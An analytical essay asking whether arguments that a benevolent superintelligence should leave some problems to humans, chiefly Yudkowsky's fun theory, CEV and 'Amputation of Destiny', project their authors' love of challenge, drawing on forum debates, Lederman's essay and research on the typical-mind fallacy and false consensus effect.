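# Do arguments for AI restraint project their authors' love of challenge onto humanity?

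## Why a superintelligence might leave problems to humans

The restraint argument is the view that a superintelligence able to solve human problems should leave some of them to humans. A superintelligence is an AI that far outperforms the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task, and proponents of the argument suppose that it is also benevolent and works as designed. They worry about the life people would lead once a machine had dealt with every difficulty. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and a founder of the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed the argument in a series of blog essays in 2008 and 2009. Nate Soares, his colleague there, later restated it for newcomers. Critics suspect that these writers are projecting their own preferences onto other people, and have concluded that humanity needs hard problems because they love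 such problems themselves.

Suppose a disease kills a million people a year. A superintelligence could cure it today. Without its help, human researchers would take twenty years to find the same cure, and twenty million more people would die in the meantime. Anyone who wants to leave the disease to humans has to name some good in those twenty years of work that is worth the deaths.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

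Four years before that series of essays began, Yudkowsky (2004) asked in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* whose wishes a superintelligence should act on. In his opening example, a man called Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, and he asks for box A because he wrongly guesses that the diamond is there. Yudkowsky distinguishes this decision from Fred's volition, which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Fred's volition is for box B, so a helper who simply hands him box A has not helped him.

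Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this step from Fred to everybody. The AI is to act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", if we "were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together". It is to do so only "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" and "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere", and Yudkowsky adds rules of thumb for cases where people disagree. The AI is to take these wishes "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated, interpreted as we wish that interpreted", so humanity's improved wishes also determine the method of improving them.

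CEV gives an easy answer for the disease, because hardly anyone who knew of the cure would ask for twenty more years of deaths. It is much less clear whether the same AI should also manage people's careers, friendships and mistakes. In 2004, Yudkowsky thought the AI should settle on a small set of background rules, simple enough for people to learn and use, and should not optimise the details of individual lives. He gave ageing as an example of a present background rule that he would repeal. But he kept this view out of the AI's starting instructions because, he wrote, such preferences are guesses, and designers who build them in will find them hard to remove. He described the programmers as "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and he warned that he might scrap the whole proposal within a year. In his proposal, restraint is therefore a forecast of what humanity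 would want, and humanity can overrule it.

### Fun theory

Fun theory is Yudkowsky's name for the study of what would make a future without want worth living in. In his introduction to the series, quoted on the forum LessWrong's *Fun Theory* page, he responds to an old complaint by George Orwell and others that writers couldn't imagine a utopia where anyone would want to live. He adds that conservatives treat the prospect of endless boredom as a decisive argument against longer lifespans, and occasionally against the whole Enlightenment hope of a better future. Yudkowsky wanted longer lifespans and needed to show that people could enjoy them, so the restraint argument began as a defence of ambitious technology.

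Yudkowsky's first attempt at a theory of fun, *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), which he has since marked as obsolete, uses problem-solving as its model. Working out how to solve a Rubik's Cube for the first time is a lot of fun. Solving another scrambled cube by the same method is much less fun, though it may be relaxing. A mind that grows more intelligent therefore needs new and harder problems. Yudkowsky guessed, from the step between apes and humans, that the supply of such problems grows much faster than intelligence does, but he admitted that he couldn't prove it mathematically. He first presents problem-solving as one sufficient kind of fun, with others possible, but later in the essay he calls emotional involvement in an ever-expanding space of new problems "necessary and sufficient" for acceptable fun that never runs out. A critic looking for projection could start there, because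 Yudkowsky has turned an activity that would keep one kind of mind happy into a condition for everyone's lasting happiness.

By *31 Laws of Fun* (January 2009), his summary of the series, Yudkowsky had extended the list of goods well beyond puzzles. He asks the reader to picture a typical day for someone who has lived in utopia for a while. A tired peasant would be delighted to hear that nobody need ever work again, but may be much less pleased two months later. Yudkowsky thinks that making a life easier, like making a video game easier, does not always improve it, and he would remove drudgery to make room for better challenges. He wants people to keep having experiences that teach them something, at a rate that suits how fast they learn. He also wants them to live by their own strength. Hunter-gatherers strung their own bows and wove their own baskets, whereas utopian writers tend to give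 their characters buttons that do increasingly incomprehensible things for them. He says it is better to ask what the inhabitants of a utopia could do with their own brains and bodies, or with tools they understand how to build.

Yudkowsky resists the compromise of offering relief (having a problem removed without effort of one's own) to those who want it and difficulty to the rest. He argues that a way around a challenge makes the challenge feel less real, even to somebody who refuses to take it. By this argument, researchers who spent twenty years on a disease while the finished cure sat in a sealed envelope on the shelf would be playing at research. If he is right, one person's difficulty depends on the absence of relief for everyone nearby, which is a problem for neighbours who never wanted the difficulty. Alicorn, a contributor to the same forum, wrote in the discussion of *Local Ordinances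 of Fun* (2012) that living by one's own strength held no great appeal and that nobody should enforce it.

Yudkowsky wrote the thirty-one laws as advice to novelists and futurists, so he supports them with stories that fail, games, and the feelings he expects readers to have. He also claims that most people do not like being overshadowed, but cites no survey or experiment.

### The Minds, the lion and the playing field

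That claim about overshadowing comes from Yudkowsky's *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), his longest argument for restraint, which he makes through Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. The Culture is a fictional society about eleven thousand years old. Its people are healthy and beautiful, live for some four hundred years, and have no need for money because machines can make whatever they ask for. Artificial superintelligences called Minds run the large ships and population centres. The one desire the Culture cannot satisfy from within is the urge not to feel useless. It satisfies that urge through Contact, a department that studies less advanced civilisations and sometimes interferes in their history for their own good.

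Yudkowsky begins with his smaller complaints about the Culture. Its games are complicated, but they have no lasting consequences and play no part in anyone's life story. When citizens want something, they ask a Mind how to get it, and the Mind provides it and never tells them to work it out alone. The people do not seem to grow any cleverer in four centuries. In the Culture, a patient with the disease would be well by evening, and a patient's daughter who dreamed of finding the cure would learn that the Minds had known it since before she was born.

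Yudkowsky's main complaint about Banks's Culture is that the Minds take over the role of main character from its citizens. He compares them to Aslan, the great talking lion in Narnia, C. S. Lewis's children's story on Christian themes. Four children fight the White Witch with Aslan's help, but Aslan had mustered and led the armies before they arrived, he is the one who defeats her, and he has no evident need of the children. Yudkowsky thinks the plot would make more sense without Aslan, since the children could then lead the armies themselves. He sets aside the complaint that the Minds manipulate people, because perfectly courteous Minds would overshadow humans just as thoroughly.

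He asks the reader to imagine the Culture's technology, health, wealth and freedom without the Minds, and to say whether that would be better. He also answers protests he expects from fellow enthusiasts for advanced technology. One is that nobody can remove the Minds and keep the wealth. He replies that this objector now accepts the Minds as a drawback of the wealth and no longer claims that their company is good in itself. Another protest is that he wants to keep intelligent life from its destiny. He replies that humans should grow into Minds themselves, at whatever pace makes for a good life. Even if the galaxy will contain Minds in the end, he sees a reason to wait, because people born later could start out as Minds or have a temperament suited to being overshadowed. The six billion people then alive had neither advantage.

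Yudkowsky would build the first superintelligence without subjective experience if possible, partly because nobody can undo the creation of a new kind of sentient being. It would be a powerful process for steering the future, with no life of its own. He asks whether it should go on to create sentient Minds, or let humans grow up and decide that for themselves. "There is nothing except our own preferences, out of which to construct the Future," he writes, so he treats the reader's preference as highly informative, though not conclusive. This step works only if readers answer as he expects and their answers resemble everyone else's, and he gives no evidence for either assumption.

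"Amputation of Destiny" argues that the Minds do not need the humans, yet "the humans need to be needed". Creatures with human emotions should therefore not have to compete with superintelligences on equal terms. The alternatives are either to keep superintelligences out of the competition or to make creatures with different emotions. Giving people small roles that any Mind could instantly fill better would not meet their need to be needed, and neither would the good works of Contact, for the same reason.

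None of this is a reason not to cure the disease. Yudkowsky says in the same essay that when people need rescue, you rescue them as fast as possible and then you are done. But he thinks rescue can't give life a lasting meaning, because a civilisation that succeeds at it runs out of people to rescue. On his view, the superintelligence should cure the disease today but should not then become everybody's physician, adviser and fixer.

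### Soares and the worry of strangers

Years later, in *Would we even want AI to solve all our problems?*, Soares answered an objection he kept hearing. When people outside his field brought up politics or global warming, he would remark that most such problems would be easier with superintelligent friends, and they would ask whether a life without problems wouldn't be rather terrible. He told them they were completely right, and that an AI that aggressively solved everyone's problems could drain the joy and meaning out of life.

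Soares guesses that a good future leaves people real decisions with real consequences, including the chance to get things badly wrong, in a universe that still has obstacles. He also wants to end a great deal of senseless death, and to stop brief lapses of judgment from bringing horrific, irreversible punishment. *31 Laws of Fun* illustrates the same idea with a world in which touching a hot stove still raises a blister, but glancing away for two seconds no longer puts anyone in a wheelchair for life. A disease that strikes at random is a clear case of senseless death, so Soares too would presumably take the cure. In the long term, he wants to build AIs that come to care about what humans care about, rather than program his guess into them. He thinks the first powerful AIs should do something minimal that ends the period of acute danger and gives people time to think.

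His report about strangers bears on the charge of projection because it suggests that people outside the small circle of AI theorists share the worry, but the evidence is thin. He doesn't say how many people raised it, and they had all chosen to talk about world problems with an AI researcher. They were also responding to a remark about AI solving large global problems, but what they described was a life with no problems at all, which is a much stranger prospect. We don't learn what they would have said about AI curing one disease.

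A reader made almost the same argument in a comment on Soares's essay. If we could end cancer forever by pushing a button, the reader wrote, no sane person would refuse, however much medical researchers enjoy being part of the search. The reader distinguished problems we tackle for the solution from those we tackle for fun, but saw a difficulty with this distinction, since a problem may be more absorbing and rewarding precisely because a lot depends on the answer.

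### Challenge, agency, being needed and growth

These essays don't clearly separate obstacles, strength, destiny and usefulness, so a reader who agrees about one can easily accept the others. The disease example shows that they are distinct. Showing that few people enjoy difficulty answers only part of the argument, because most of what Yudkowsky and Soares want to protect is something other than difficulty.

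Love of challenge is valuing difficulty for its own sake, beyond what overcoming it brings. If an AI cures the disease studied by a virologist who loves challenge, she loses a wonderful problem. But any other problem of the same depth would suit her, and nobody would have to die while she worked on it. Love of challenge is therefore a reason to leave people some hard problems, but not this disease in particular. The exception is a virologist who is satisfied only by problems with lives at stake, and it is hard to see why patients should remain at risk for her sake.

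Agency is deciding and acting for oneself, whether or not the task is hard. Choosing whom to live with may take no effort, but most people would still object if a machine did it for them. Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* (2009) argues that help from a much stronger agent can undermine agency when it is so thorough that results no longer depend on your choices, or when you believe it is so reliable that you stop using your own strength, as some children with large trust funds do. Concealing the help would not solve this, because Yudkowsky wants to actually steer his own life rather than merely believe he does.

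Yudkowsky makes the first danger precise with an example about money. An AI wants you to end up with at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750 yourself, so it gives you $250. By one reckoning, you earned 99.975 per cent of the million. By another, your earnings counted for nothing, because if you had been going to idle, the AI would have foreseen it and given you the whole million. If you earn *e* and the target is *T*, the AI pays *T* − *e*, so your total is *T* for any *e* below *T*. If the AI instead gives you a flat million regardless of what you earn, your total is *T* + *e*, in this case $1,999,750, and every dollar you earn adds a dollar. The second AI has helped you far more and constrained your life less. Someone who holds the $250 gift fixed will object that idling would have left you with only $250. Yudkowsky acknowledges this objection but still sides with the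 second reckoning, and he accepts the odd result that he cares how the AI decided on its gift as well as what the gift was.

A cure for the disease is like the flat million because the AI gives it to everybody and leaves them to decide what to do with the extra years. An AI that held each person's health at a set level, whether they smoked or went running, would be like the top-up. As a remedy, Yudkowsky suggests a world with better rules, as stable and indifferent to individuals as gravity, which people can learn and use for their own purposes. He gives cancer as a case where none of this applies. He writes in *Free to Optimize* that if he were trying to cure it, he would not care whether he or the AI succeeded.

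Growth in ability is another good, and it need not depend on difficulty either. A medical student becomes more capable by learning cures that others found long ago, and a good teacher makes the learning easier. If the AI cures the disease and then explains the biology, human understanding may grow faster than it would have in twenty years of unaided research. Yudkowsky would accept only part of this. According to the LessWrong summary of *Living By Your Own Strength* (2008), he thinks reading something in a book is much less fun than discovering it, and he blames part of modern people's unease on tools they could neither make nor explain. But he recognises how much civilisation owes to specialists, and he imagines people taking abilities back into themselves only once they have power to spare, a point that curing the disease would bring closer.

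Being needed is the hardest of these goods to save. A person has it when they do something that others would otherwise lack. The night nurse on the ward and the brother who drives a patient to the clinic both have it, even if their work is easy and teaches them nothing. The cure ends it for both of them. A puzzle can't replace it, because nobody lacks anything when a puzzle goes unsolved. Keeping the Minds from intervening would not obviously restore it either, because healthy, long-lived and increasingly capable people would need one another less and less even without a superintelligence.

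Yudkowsky described this problem in *Singularity Fun Theory*, six years before he wrote that humans need to be needed. He observed that you can help someone you love only if they badly want something and can't get it alone. He considered leaving people a small, managed amount of unhappiness for others to relieve, adjusting human emotions so that providing a benefit would feel as satisfying as preventing a disaster, and creating elaborate social games in which a player can win a kingdom only with another's help. None of these ideas quite satisfied him. He wrote that he could accept a future in which altruism had become rare, provided that everyone got the chance to practice it at least once.

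## The charge of projection, premise by premise

### What Yudkowsky's readers said in 2008

In the comments under *Amputation of Destiny*, a reader called Unknown guessed that CEV would horrify Yudkowsky and please most other people. Unknown called this obvious because Yudkowsky's personal morality was so different from everybody else's. If people on reflection still wanted the Minds to look after them, an AI built to Yudkowsky's own specification would arrange that, and he would have to live in something like the Culture.

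Yudkowsky did not deny that his values were unusual, and he asked how much of the difference came from each of four causes. He might have moved further than other people towards reflective equilibrium, the state someone reaches by adjusting general principles and particular judgements until they agree. He might have made an unusual mistake in answering a question that everyone shares. He might be, in his words, an "evil mutant". Or he might have fallen into an "uncommon but self-consistent attractor", a set of values that few people reach but that remains stable on reflection.

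If Yudkowsky has thought further than other people, they will agree with him once they catch up, and his distaste for the Minds is a good forecast of theirs. If he has made a mistake, he would drop the preference on learning of it and be as content with CEV as anyone. Unknown's prediction holds permanently only if Yudkowsky is a mutant or has settled in a rare attractor. He and everyone who disagrees with him could then reflect forever without changing their minds.

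Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, suggested that upbringing might explain Yudkowsky's very unusual values without any mutation. Young people can absorb a wide range of basic moral concerns, he wrote, and Yudkowsky grew up with science fiction and Modern Orthodox Judaism, though genes for personality probably played a part too. Yudkowsky classed this as a rare attractor. A commenter, probably Shulman again, then asked why he treated mutation separately, since an infection, a poor diet or the order in which someone meets two good arguments could equally determine where their reflection ends. In a February 2009 essay, Yudkowsky argued that people underestimate how much their childhood experiences shape their beliefs and attitudes, according to a one-line summary passed on by a forum member, MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] Formative Youth*.

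Robin Hanson, the economist who ran Overcoming Bias, the blog where the series first appeared, agreed with Unknown. In a comment collected in *All of Robin_Hanson2's Comments + Replies*, he wrote that Yudkowsky's intuitions about desirable futures differed greatly from those of many of the blog's readers, and probably even more from those of humanity at large. He saw little evidence that they differed merely because Yudkowsky had come closer to reflective equilibrium. He wanted Yudkowsky to give arguments that engaged with moral philosophy, and asked what the point was of "just hearing his wish lists".

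Hanson thought the lists pointless unless Yudkowsky was likely to have vastly more influence than other people. In another comment, he considered a case where they would matter a good deal. If Yudkowsky meant to judge AI designs by how well they matched his moral intuitions, Hanson wrote, everyone else had reason to worry about how far to trust those intuitions.

Yudkowsky answered that, besides stating a preference, he had described what he disliked about the Minds and offered Narnia as a simpler story with the same fault. He could not see how to argue about what people value for its own sake, or explain why something didn't strike him as fun, except by sharing the mental images that call up the preference. He added that he was writing against religion as well as defending ambitious technology, and wanted to show that nobody has arranged the present world for human flourishing.

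Hanson distrusted persuasion by images. After Yudkowsky posted a story built on moral dilemmas, Hanson (2009) remarked that Yudkowsky had presumably chosen them to move readers towards his own beliefs, and that he would rather read academics who argue explicitly. Yudkowsky has a fair point that argument alone cannot fully settle what people enjoy. But an image reveals only the preferences of the people who respond to it. To learn what humanity prefers, someone would have to show the image to a great many people and count their responses.

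The readers who did respond disagreed. One definitely wanted superintelligences nearby, for the sake of diversity, and never expected to be the main character of the story. Another asked for a place in the Culture, and suggested that anyone whose life lost its meaning merely because the Culture existed should modify themselves. A third pointed out that we want responsibility for our ultimate goals but call a plumber when the tap breaks. Someone also observed that most of humanity already believes in all-powerful beings who watch over human welfare, which is hard to reconcile with a universal dislike of being overshadowed. These were readers of a specialist blog, so their answers can refute a claim about everyone but can't establish what most people want. Unknown and Hanson offered no evidence about most people either.

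### Lederman's suspicion of himself

Harvey Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, makes a similar charge against people like himself. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (2025), a guest essay on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, he describes fits of dread that have come about once a week since the release of ChatGPT. He dreads a future in which everyone has lost their job, even if AI has gone as well as it could and left no disease or other serious need for humans to deal with. He is examining the same wish for real problems, though he does not discuss Yudkowsky and is writing about automation rather than what a superintelligence ought to do.

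Lederman traces his dread to his childhood, when his family treated scientists as heroes and he came to feel that a discovery could make a life go well. He tests that feeling by considering Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin. If it turned out that an alien had found penicillin thousands of years earlier, Lederman argues, nobody would think Fleming's life any worse, because he still relieved all that suffering. So a discovery matters for what it brings about, whether or not it came first. But the example is limited, because people still needed Fleming's discovery despite the alien's. If an AI had handed out the cure, he would no longer have been needed, as well as no longer being first.

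Lederman therefore treats service separately, and he concedes much more there. He thinks work that meets other people's needs is good in itself, and that everyone should agree its disappearance would be some loss. But he disagrees with "hardline pessimists", who hold that nothing could make up for the loss, because he thinks they often overlook how bad most work is. He cites Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan who couldn't find a job that left him time for himself. Luo's 2021 post in praise of "lying flat" spread among overworked young Chinese.

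Lederman counts the young Karl Marx among the pessimists. In notes from 1844, Marx described people realising their nature by producing what others need. Lederman calls the pessimists' laments "misplaced machismo". He says he and Marx share the ethos of the "post-industrial professional class", which might make them both regret a world without work. But he warns against mistaking two philosophers' upbringing for the fundamental values of human life, and he can think of no stranger narcissism than regretting the end of disease because it takes away your chance to be a hero. Lederman (2026) included this passage in the portion of the essay he republished in *Life & Letters*, a magazine of his university.

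The philosopher Brian Leiter disputes the reading of Marx. He writes in *On dreading the AI future* (Leiter Reports) that for Marx, people by nature want to make things for reasons of their own, and work is free when material need doesn't compel it. Lederman replied with a passage in which Marx describes enjoying the knowledge that one's work has satisfied another person's need. Leiter accepted that the passage expresses this view but thought the view implausible and of little importance in Marx's later work. Their disagreement separates the wish to make things from the wish to be needed. The two are easy to confuse, but only the wish to be needed would go unmet if machines met every need.

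Lederman still feels the dread despite his argument. He compares it to grief for the dying dialects of Val Camonica, the Alpine valley where his wife's family lives. These dialects have separate words for chestnuts at each stage of preparation. He thinks this grief is reasonable, even though the old people there don't want to return to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal. Similarly, he can mourn the loss of needed work and still believe that a world without it could be far better than ours. He expects a future culture to revise values like his, and thinks it would be right to do so.

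### Could most people live on games?

Lederman suggests that people could find purpose in "artificial projects", such as learning a piano piece or training for a marathon, if their work were no longer needed. He takes the idea from the philosopher Bernard Suits, who described games as voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A commenter, Jason Polak, called this a sheltered view. He wrote that anyone who spends time with non-academics will see that most of them have little hope of finding real meaning without objectives beyond games.

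Lederman strongly disagreed that academics have a special talent for hobbies. He thought they were often worse at them than other people, because they love their jobs and look for value there. He enjoys rock climbing without being particularly good at it. He also mentioned a reader of the essay who seemed to think him a bit of an alien for not seeing that family and friends are the only real source of meaning.

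Polak and Lederman both accuse academics of assuming that other people are like them. Polak thinks academics overestimate how many people could be content with games, while Lederman thinks they overestimate how many people need work. If Polak is right, ordinary people want real problems, and only a comfortable minority could do without them. Neither offers figures, so the exchange supports critics of the restraint argument no more than it supports defenders.

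The other comments are just as divided. Hyman Rosen, retired for over four years, was happy with films, books and video games, although people had told him he wouldn't be. Alex K was worried about his father, a 70-year-old engineer who had lost his job and was unlikely to find another in his field. But Alex K also wondered whether he was projecting, because he felt that he might as well die if he could never work, while most people he had talked to would love to retire early. Lederman loved this comment and replied that the feeling might belong to one time of life, or be "one way one culture is now", and that many of the people building advanced AI probably share it.

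### The charge in four steps

The complaints against Yudkowsky and Lederman's complaint against himself fit together into one argument:

1. The writers prefer a world with problems left in it for humans to solve.
2. They present this preference as what humanity would want.
3. The preference comes from a temperament or social position that most people lack.
4. So the preference is poor evidence of what humanity wants.

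The first premise holds for Yudkowsky and Soares only with large exceptions, since neither would keep deadly diseases around as challenges. Much of Yudkowsky's objection to the Minds is also about being overshadowed rather than about difficulty, and someone who hates puzzles could dislike being overshadowed too. The premise fits Lederman worst. He would miss doing work that is needed, but he thinks the world could be better without it, so a critic can cite his feelings in support of the charge but not his conclusion.

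*Amputation of Destiny* is mixed evidence on whether these writers speak for humanity. Yudkowsky writes there that people now alive "might prefer to stay on as the main characters, for now", and he presents the appeal of growing in strength as something that seems obvious to him. Towards the end, however, he says without qualification that humans need to be needed and need a destiny of their own, with the Minds off their playing field. His *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) is also mixed. He names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities, and claims that losing any one of them would destroy most of the expected value of the future. In the same passage he calls drawing up such a list a fool's errand, because human nature is so complicated.

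According to the forum's summary of that essay, *[SEQ RERUN] In Praise of Boredom* (2013), "we" want never to tire of breathing or thinking, but we do want to tire of replaying the same level of a video game. Hanson doubted the "we" and asked Yudkowsky whether this was "the Eliezer concept of boring, instead of the human concept". He wrote that plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and that when they want a new car or a promotion, they want it for the status and don't expect to learn anything. Another reader wrote that some people enjoy the racing game Mario Kart thousands of times over, while others must have the next Final Fantasy, and that an AI would waste resources by giving the Mario Kart players a new Final Fantasy.

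Yudkowsky's best defence is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which he cites in "Amputation of Destiny" as a way to avoid settling moral questions in advance. The premise fits some of his sentences but not the machine he wanted to build. CEV doesn't answer Hanson's worry about design, though. Programmers would have to decide what counts as knowing more or growing up farther together, and they might keep adjusting those definitions until the results looked right to them.

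The premise about temperament and position combines a claim about where the preference came from with a claim about how rare it is. The critics disagree about where it came from. Shulman suggested a particular childhood, and Lederman blames the ethos of a class. Hanson suspected ambition in one comment, writing that nearly everyone has some influence and that the problem is people who want a large percentage of it. In another he suspected an "intuitive revulsion" at depending on others. Any of them could be right about the origin and wrong about the rarity, because people can come to want the same thing for different reasons. One of Lederman's commenters argued that workers came to value hard work because they had to work to survive, and that the rich use hard work to justify their wealth. The writers may have committed the typical-mind fallacy, by assuming without good evidence that other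 minds want what theirs do, or they may have absorbed the taste of their class. In either case, only evidence about other people can show how rare the preference is.

The step from there to poor evidence is sound. Let *H* be the hypothesis that most people want problems left to them, and let *E* be the fact that a writer on utopia wants this. *E* supports *H* only to the extent that *P*(*E* | *H*) / *P*(*E* | not *H*) is greater than 1. Suppose that the people who write such essays mostly love hard problems. Perhaps 90 per cent of them would want problems left to humans if most of humanity agreed, and 85 per cent if most of humanity did not. The ratio is then about 1.06, and a reader who started at even odds would end up about 51 per cent confident in *H*. The figures are invented, but any selection effect in which the trait being studied also filters who is observed pushes the ratio towards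 1. The essays would then barely support *H*, though they would not count against it.

### A modest conclusion and a strong one

A critic can conclude from this that the preference for challenge is not universal and that nobody should build for humanity as though it were. The comments establish this, because a single reader who sincerely asks for the Culture is a counterexample. The four steps don't establish the stronger conclusion that the preference deserves no weight at all when people decide what a superintelligence should do.

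If only one person in twenty wants real problems, that is still 400 million people in a population of eight billion, and the future belongs to them too. If the programmers of CEV should have the same vote as everyone else, so should people who love hard problems. The reader who compared Mario Kart with Final Fantasy similarly proposed that the two kinds of player split the available resources equally, with the lovers of complexity using up their half much sooner. Of the readers who answered Unknown, however, one found median humanity frightening, and another asked whether it would be fair to make a separate CEV for geeks. Someone replied that it would not be fair, but that they weren't sure how much they cared.

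An equal split works only if each group can ignore the other. If Yudkowsky is right that an available way around a challenge spoils it for everyone, the 400 million could have what they want only if the other 7.6 billion went without relief. The reader who asked for the Culture thought people with such a demanding preference should change themselves instead. The preference can have some weight and still be outweighed, because people would die if everyone else had to forgo a cure. A request for only a separate place to struggle in would require very little of others.

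A critic might also try to reach the strong conclusion with a debunking argument, on which a preference loses its authority once we know its cause. Hanson came close to taking this view of his own preferences. He admitted that childhood experiences had influenced his tastes and values, saw no good reason to expect those to be especially good ones, and said he would let them change as far as he could. Lederman draws a more modest conclusion. He knows where his love of needed work came from and still counts losing such work as a real loss, though he thinks love, friendship and art could more than make up for it.

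### Reasons for restraint that need no love of challenge

Someone who would be happy never to solve another problem can still fear that a superintelligence will make a mistake. Yudkowsky's point that nobody can undo the creation of sentient Minds rests on this fear. Hanson dismissed the wish lists, but he too was cautious about great power. He advised Yudkowsky to make "no sudden moves" and to think very carefully before doing anything, and he thought the time to pause was before making something that takes over, whether or not it was sentient. A reader of *Visualizing Eutopia*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, objected to a similar answer from Robin, arguing that with unlimited power and foresight you can search all possible actions for the one whose consequences you like best, and undo anything that goes wrong. This is true of a power that never misjudges what people will like, but the fear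 was that a superintelligence might misjudge it. Testing reduces the risk of error, so that risk justifies only limited restraint. It could justify a year of trials for the cure in the earlier example, but hardly twenty years of unaided research.

Consent is another reason. In "Amputation of Destiny", Yudkowsky refuses to create a sentient superintelligence "on my own authority", because he would be deciding other people's future for them. A person may want an easy life and still object when a stranger arranges it without asking. Hanson thought the hard questions were whom you trust to remove your choices, and whether they may do so even if you don't trust them. But consent also limits restraint, because anyone who withholds the cure for the sake of human growth is overriding the patients who ask for it.

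Other people worry about who will own AI. Leiter thinks the real challenge is who controls its immense productive power. He expects the first humane society in history if that power frees people from necessary labour, and something close to barbarism if it only makes the rich richer. Mateus Araújo, a commenter on Lederman's essay, once wanted to eliminate AI because humans would lose their agency. He now calls that loss a "luxury problem", because he sees the owners of AI firing as many people as they can and expects everyone else to have to fight for survival. Nilima Nigam, another commenter, has no confidence that governments can help people through the upheaval when none of them can properly tax giant multinationals. Lederman agrees that such questions matter more than his own. He hopes people will find it easier to concentrate on these questions if they recognise their dread as grief.

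These critics have dropped the restraint argument's assumption that the superintelligence is benevolent and works as designed. Their worries are a reason to keep AI under the control of institutions that answer to the public, but not to leave a disease uncured. Leiter would welcome the end of necessary labour if the benefits went to everyone.

A more personal reason for restraint concerns care for other people. A commenter called Sara, who had worked in an old people's home as a physics student, found it very sad that robots might do that job, even if patients with dementia could not tell the difference. Lederman shared her intuition but thought it hard to defend. He asked why it would still matter that the carer was human if a machine cared for people just as well and had feelings of its own, and he wanted philosophers to work out an answer. Sara's objection has nothing to do with enjoying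 hard problems, though a critic can reasonably ask how many people feel as she does.

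## Judging other minds by one's own

### The typical-mind fallacy

In *Generalizing From One Example* (2009), the American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander recounts a late nineteenth-century dispute among scholars over whether people really see pictures in their minds or only talk as if they did. Francis Galton, an English pioneer of statistics, ended it by surveying people in detail about what they saw when they imagined something. By Alexander's account, about five per cent had images as sharp as real sight, three per cent had none, and everybody else fell in between. People with and without mental images had both assumed that everyone else was like them, and those without had invented strained explanations for what the others reported.

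Alexander's former professor David Berman called this mistake the typical-mind fallacy. Berman was thinking of the basic structure of the mind, but Alexander noticed people making the same mistake about personalities and tastes, which is what critics suspect in the restraint argument. He had made it himself as a schoolteacher, when he avoided the methods he had hated at school and gave his pupils the creative lessons he would have loved. Those lessons failed, and what eventually worked was close to what he had hated. Alexander could see his lessons failing and change them, but someone who builds a superintelligence around a mistaken view of what people enjoy may not get that chance.

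The fallacy is hard to notice because another person's preference tends to look like a fault. Alexander can't sleep or study through noise, and a noisy housemate called him oversensitive. He told her to relax about dust, and only later realised that she might need neatness as badly as he needed quiet. Similarly, someone who loves challenge may see another person's wish for an easy life as laziness or passing tiredness, and someone who wants an easy life may think that praise of difficulty is a pose.

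An accusation of typical-mind fallacy can itself rest on weak evidence. In the same essay, Alexander considers men who teach seduction and make unflattering claims about what women want. Most of the women he knew said the claims were nonsense. He sided with the men, arguing that the women a shy, geeky man talks to about psychology are not a representative sample. But showing that one group is unusual doesn't show what everyone else is like. The men were no more representative, and he had only their word that they were successful.

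### The false consensus effect

Psychologists have measured a related tendency, the false consensus effect, in which people who make a choice give higher estimates of how common it is than people who reject it. The typical-mind fallacy is an error in one person's reasoning, whereas the false consensus effect is a difference between the average estimates of two groups. It can therefore appear among people who know they are unusual. *The “False Consensus Effect”* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977) gives the example of a man who walks a tightrope between skyscrapers. He realises that few people would join him, but Ross and his colleagues expect him to find his choice less odd than the rest of us do. Similarly, Yudkowsky admits that his values are unusual, but he could still underestimate how unusual they are.

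In their first study, Ross and his colleagues gave each of 320 Stanford undergraduates one of four short stories that ended in a choice. In one story, a supermarket has secretly filmed a customer praising its meat and asks permission to use the film in an advertisement. Students estimated what percentage of their peers would agree, and then said what they would do themselves. Those who would agree estimated 75.6 per cent on average, and those who would refuse estimated 57.3 per cent. Across the four stories, students who chose the first option estimated on average that 65.7 per cent of their peers would choose it, while students who chose the second estimated that 48.5 per cent would choose the first.

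The researchers then gave 80 other students a real choice. An experimenter asked each of them to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". They could refuse and still get their course credit. Across both signs, those who agreed estimated that 62.2 per cent of students would agree, while those who refused estimated 33.0 per cent. Of the 80 students, 48 (60 per cent) agreed, so the estimate from those who agreed was much closer. When two groups give different estimates, at least one must be wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which. Even if lovers of challenge think their taste is more common than other people do, their estimate could be the better one.

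In another study, the effect was weaker for ordinary tastes. Eighty students placed themselves in one of two categories on each of a long list of items and estimated how many college students belonged in each. On 32 of the 34 usable items, students gave higher estimates for a category if they belonged to it. But on the five items about personal preferences, such as brown or white bread and city or country life, the average gap was only about six percentage points. Supporters of women's liberation estimated that 57.3 per cent of students shared their view, while the others estimated 33.4 per cent, a gap of about 24 points. A wish for humanity to keep its hard problems is partly a taste and partly an opinion about how the world should be, so neither gap applies directly.

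Ross and colleagues also asked students to rate the personalities of people who would or would not wear the board. In a hypothetical version, students who said they would refuse drew much stronger conclusions about the character of someone who agreed than about someone who refused, while students who said they would agree drew about equally strong conclusions about both. People seem to treat their own choice as a normal response to the situation, and a different choice as a sign of what someone is like. Critics who trace the restraint argument to its authors' temperament may be right, but people who prefer an easy life would be inclined to make that diagnosis even if it were wrong.

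Two of the researchers' explanations apply directly to arguments about utopia. One is that people mostly know others who share their background, interests and values, so the examples that come to mind are biased. The other is that people fill in a vague description differently. Somebody who pictures the interviewer in the supermarket story as friendly will be readier to sign, and will expect others to be readier too. "A life without problems" is far vaguer than that story. One reader pictures an endless afternoon on a sofa, and another a hospital ward with no dying children. Each may conclude that anyone sensible would react as they do, although they are reacting to different futures.

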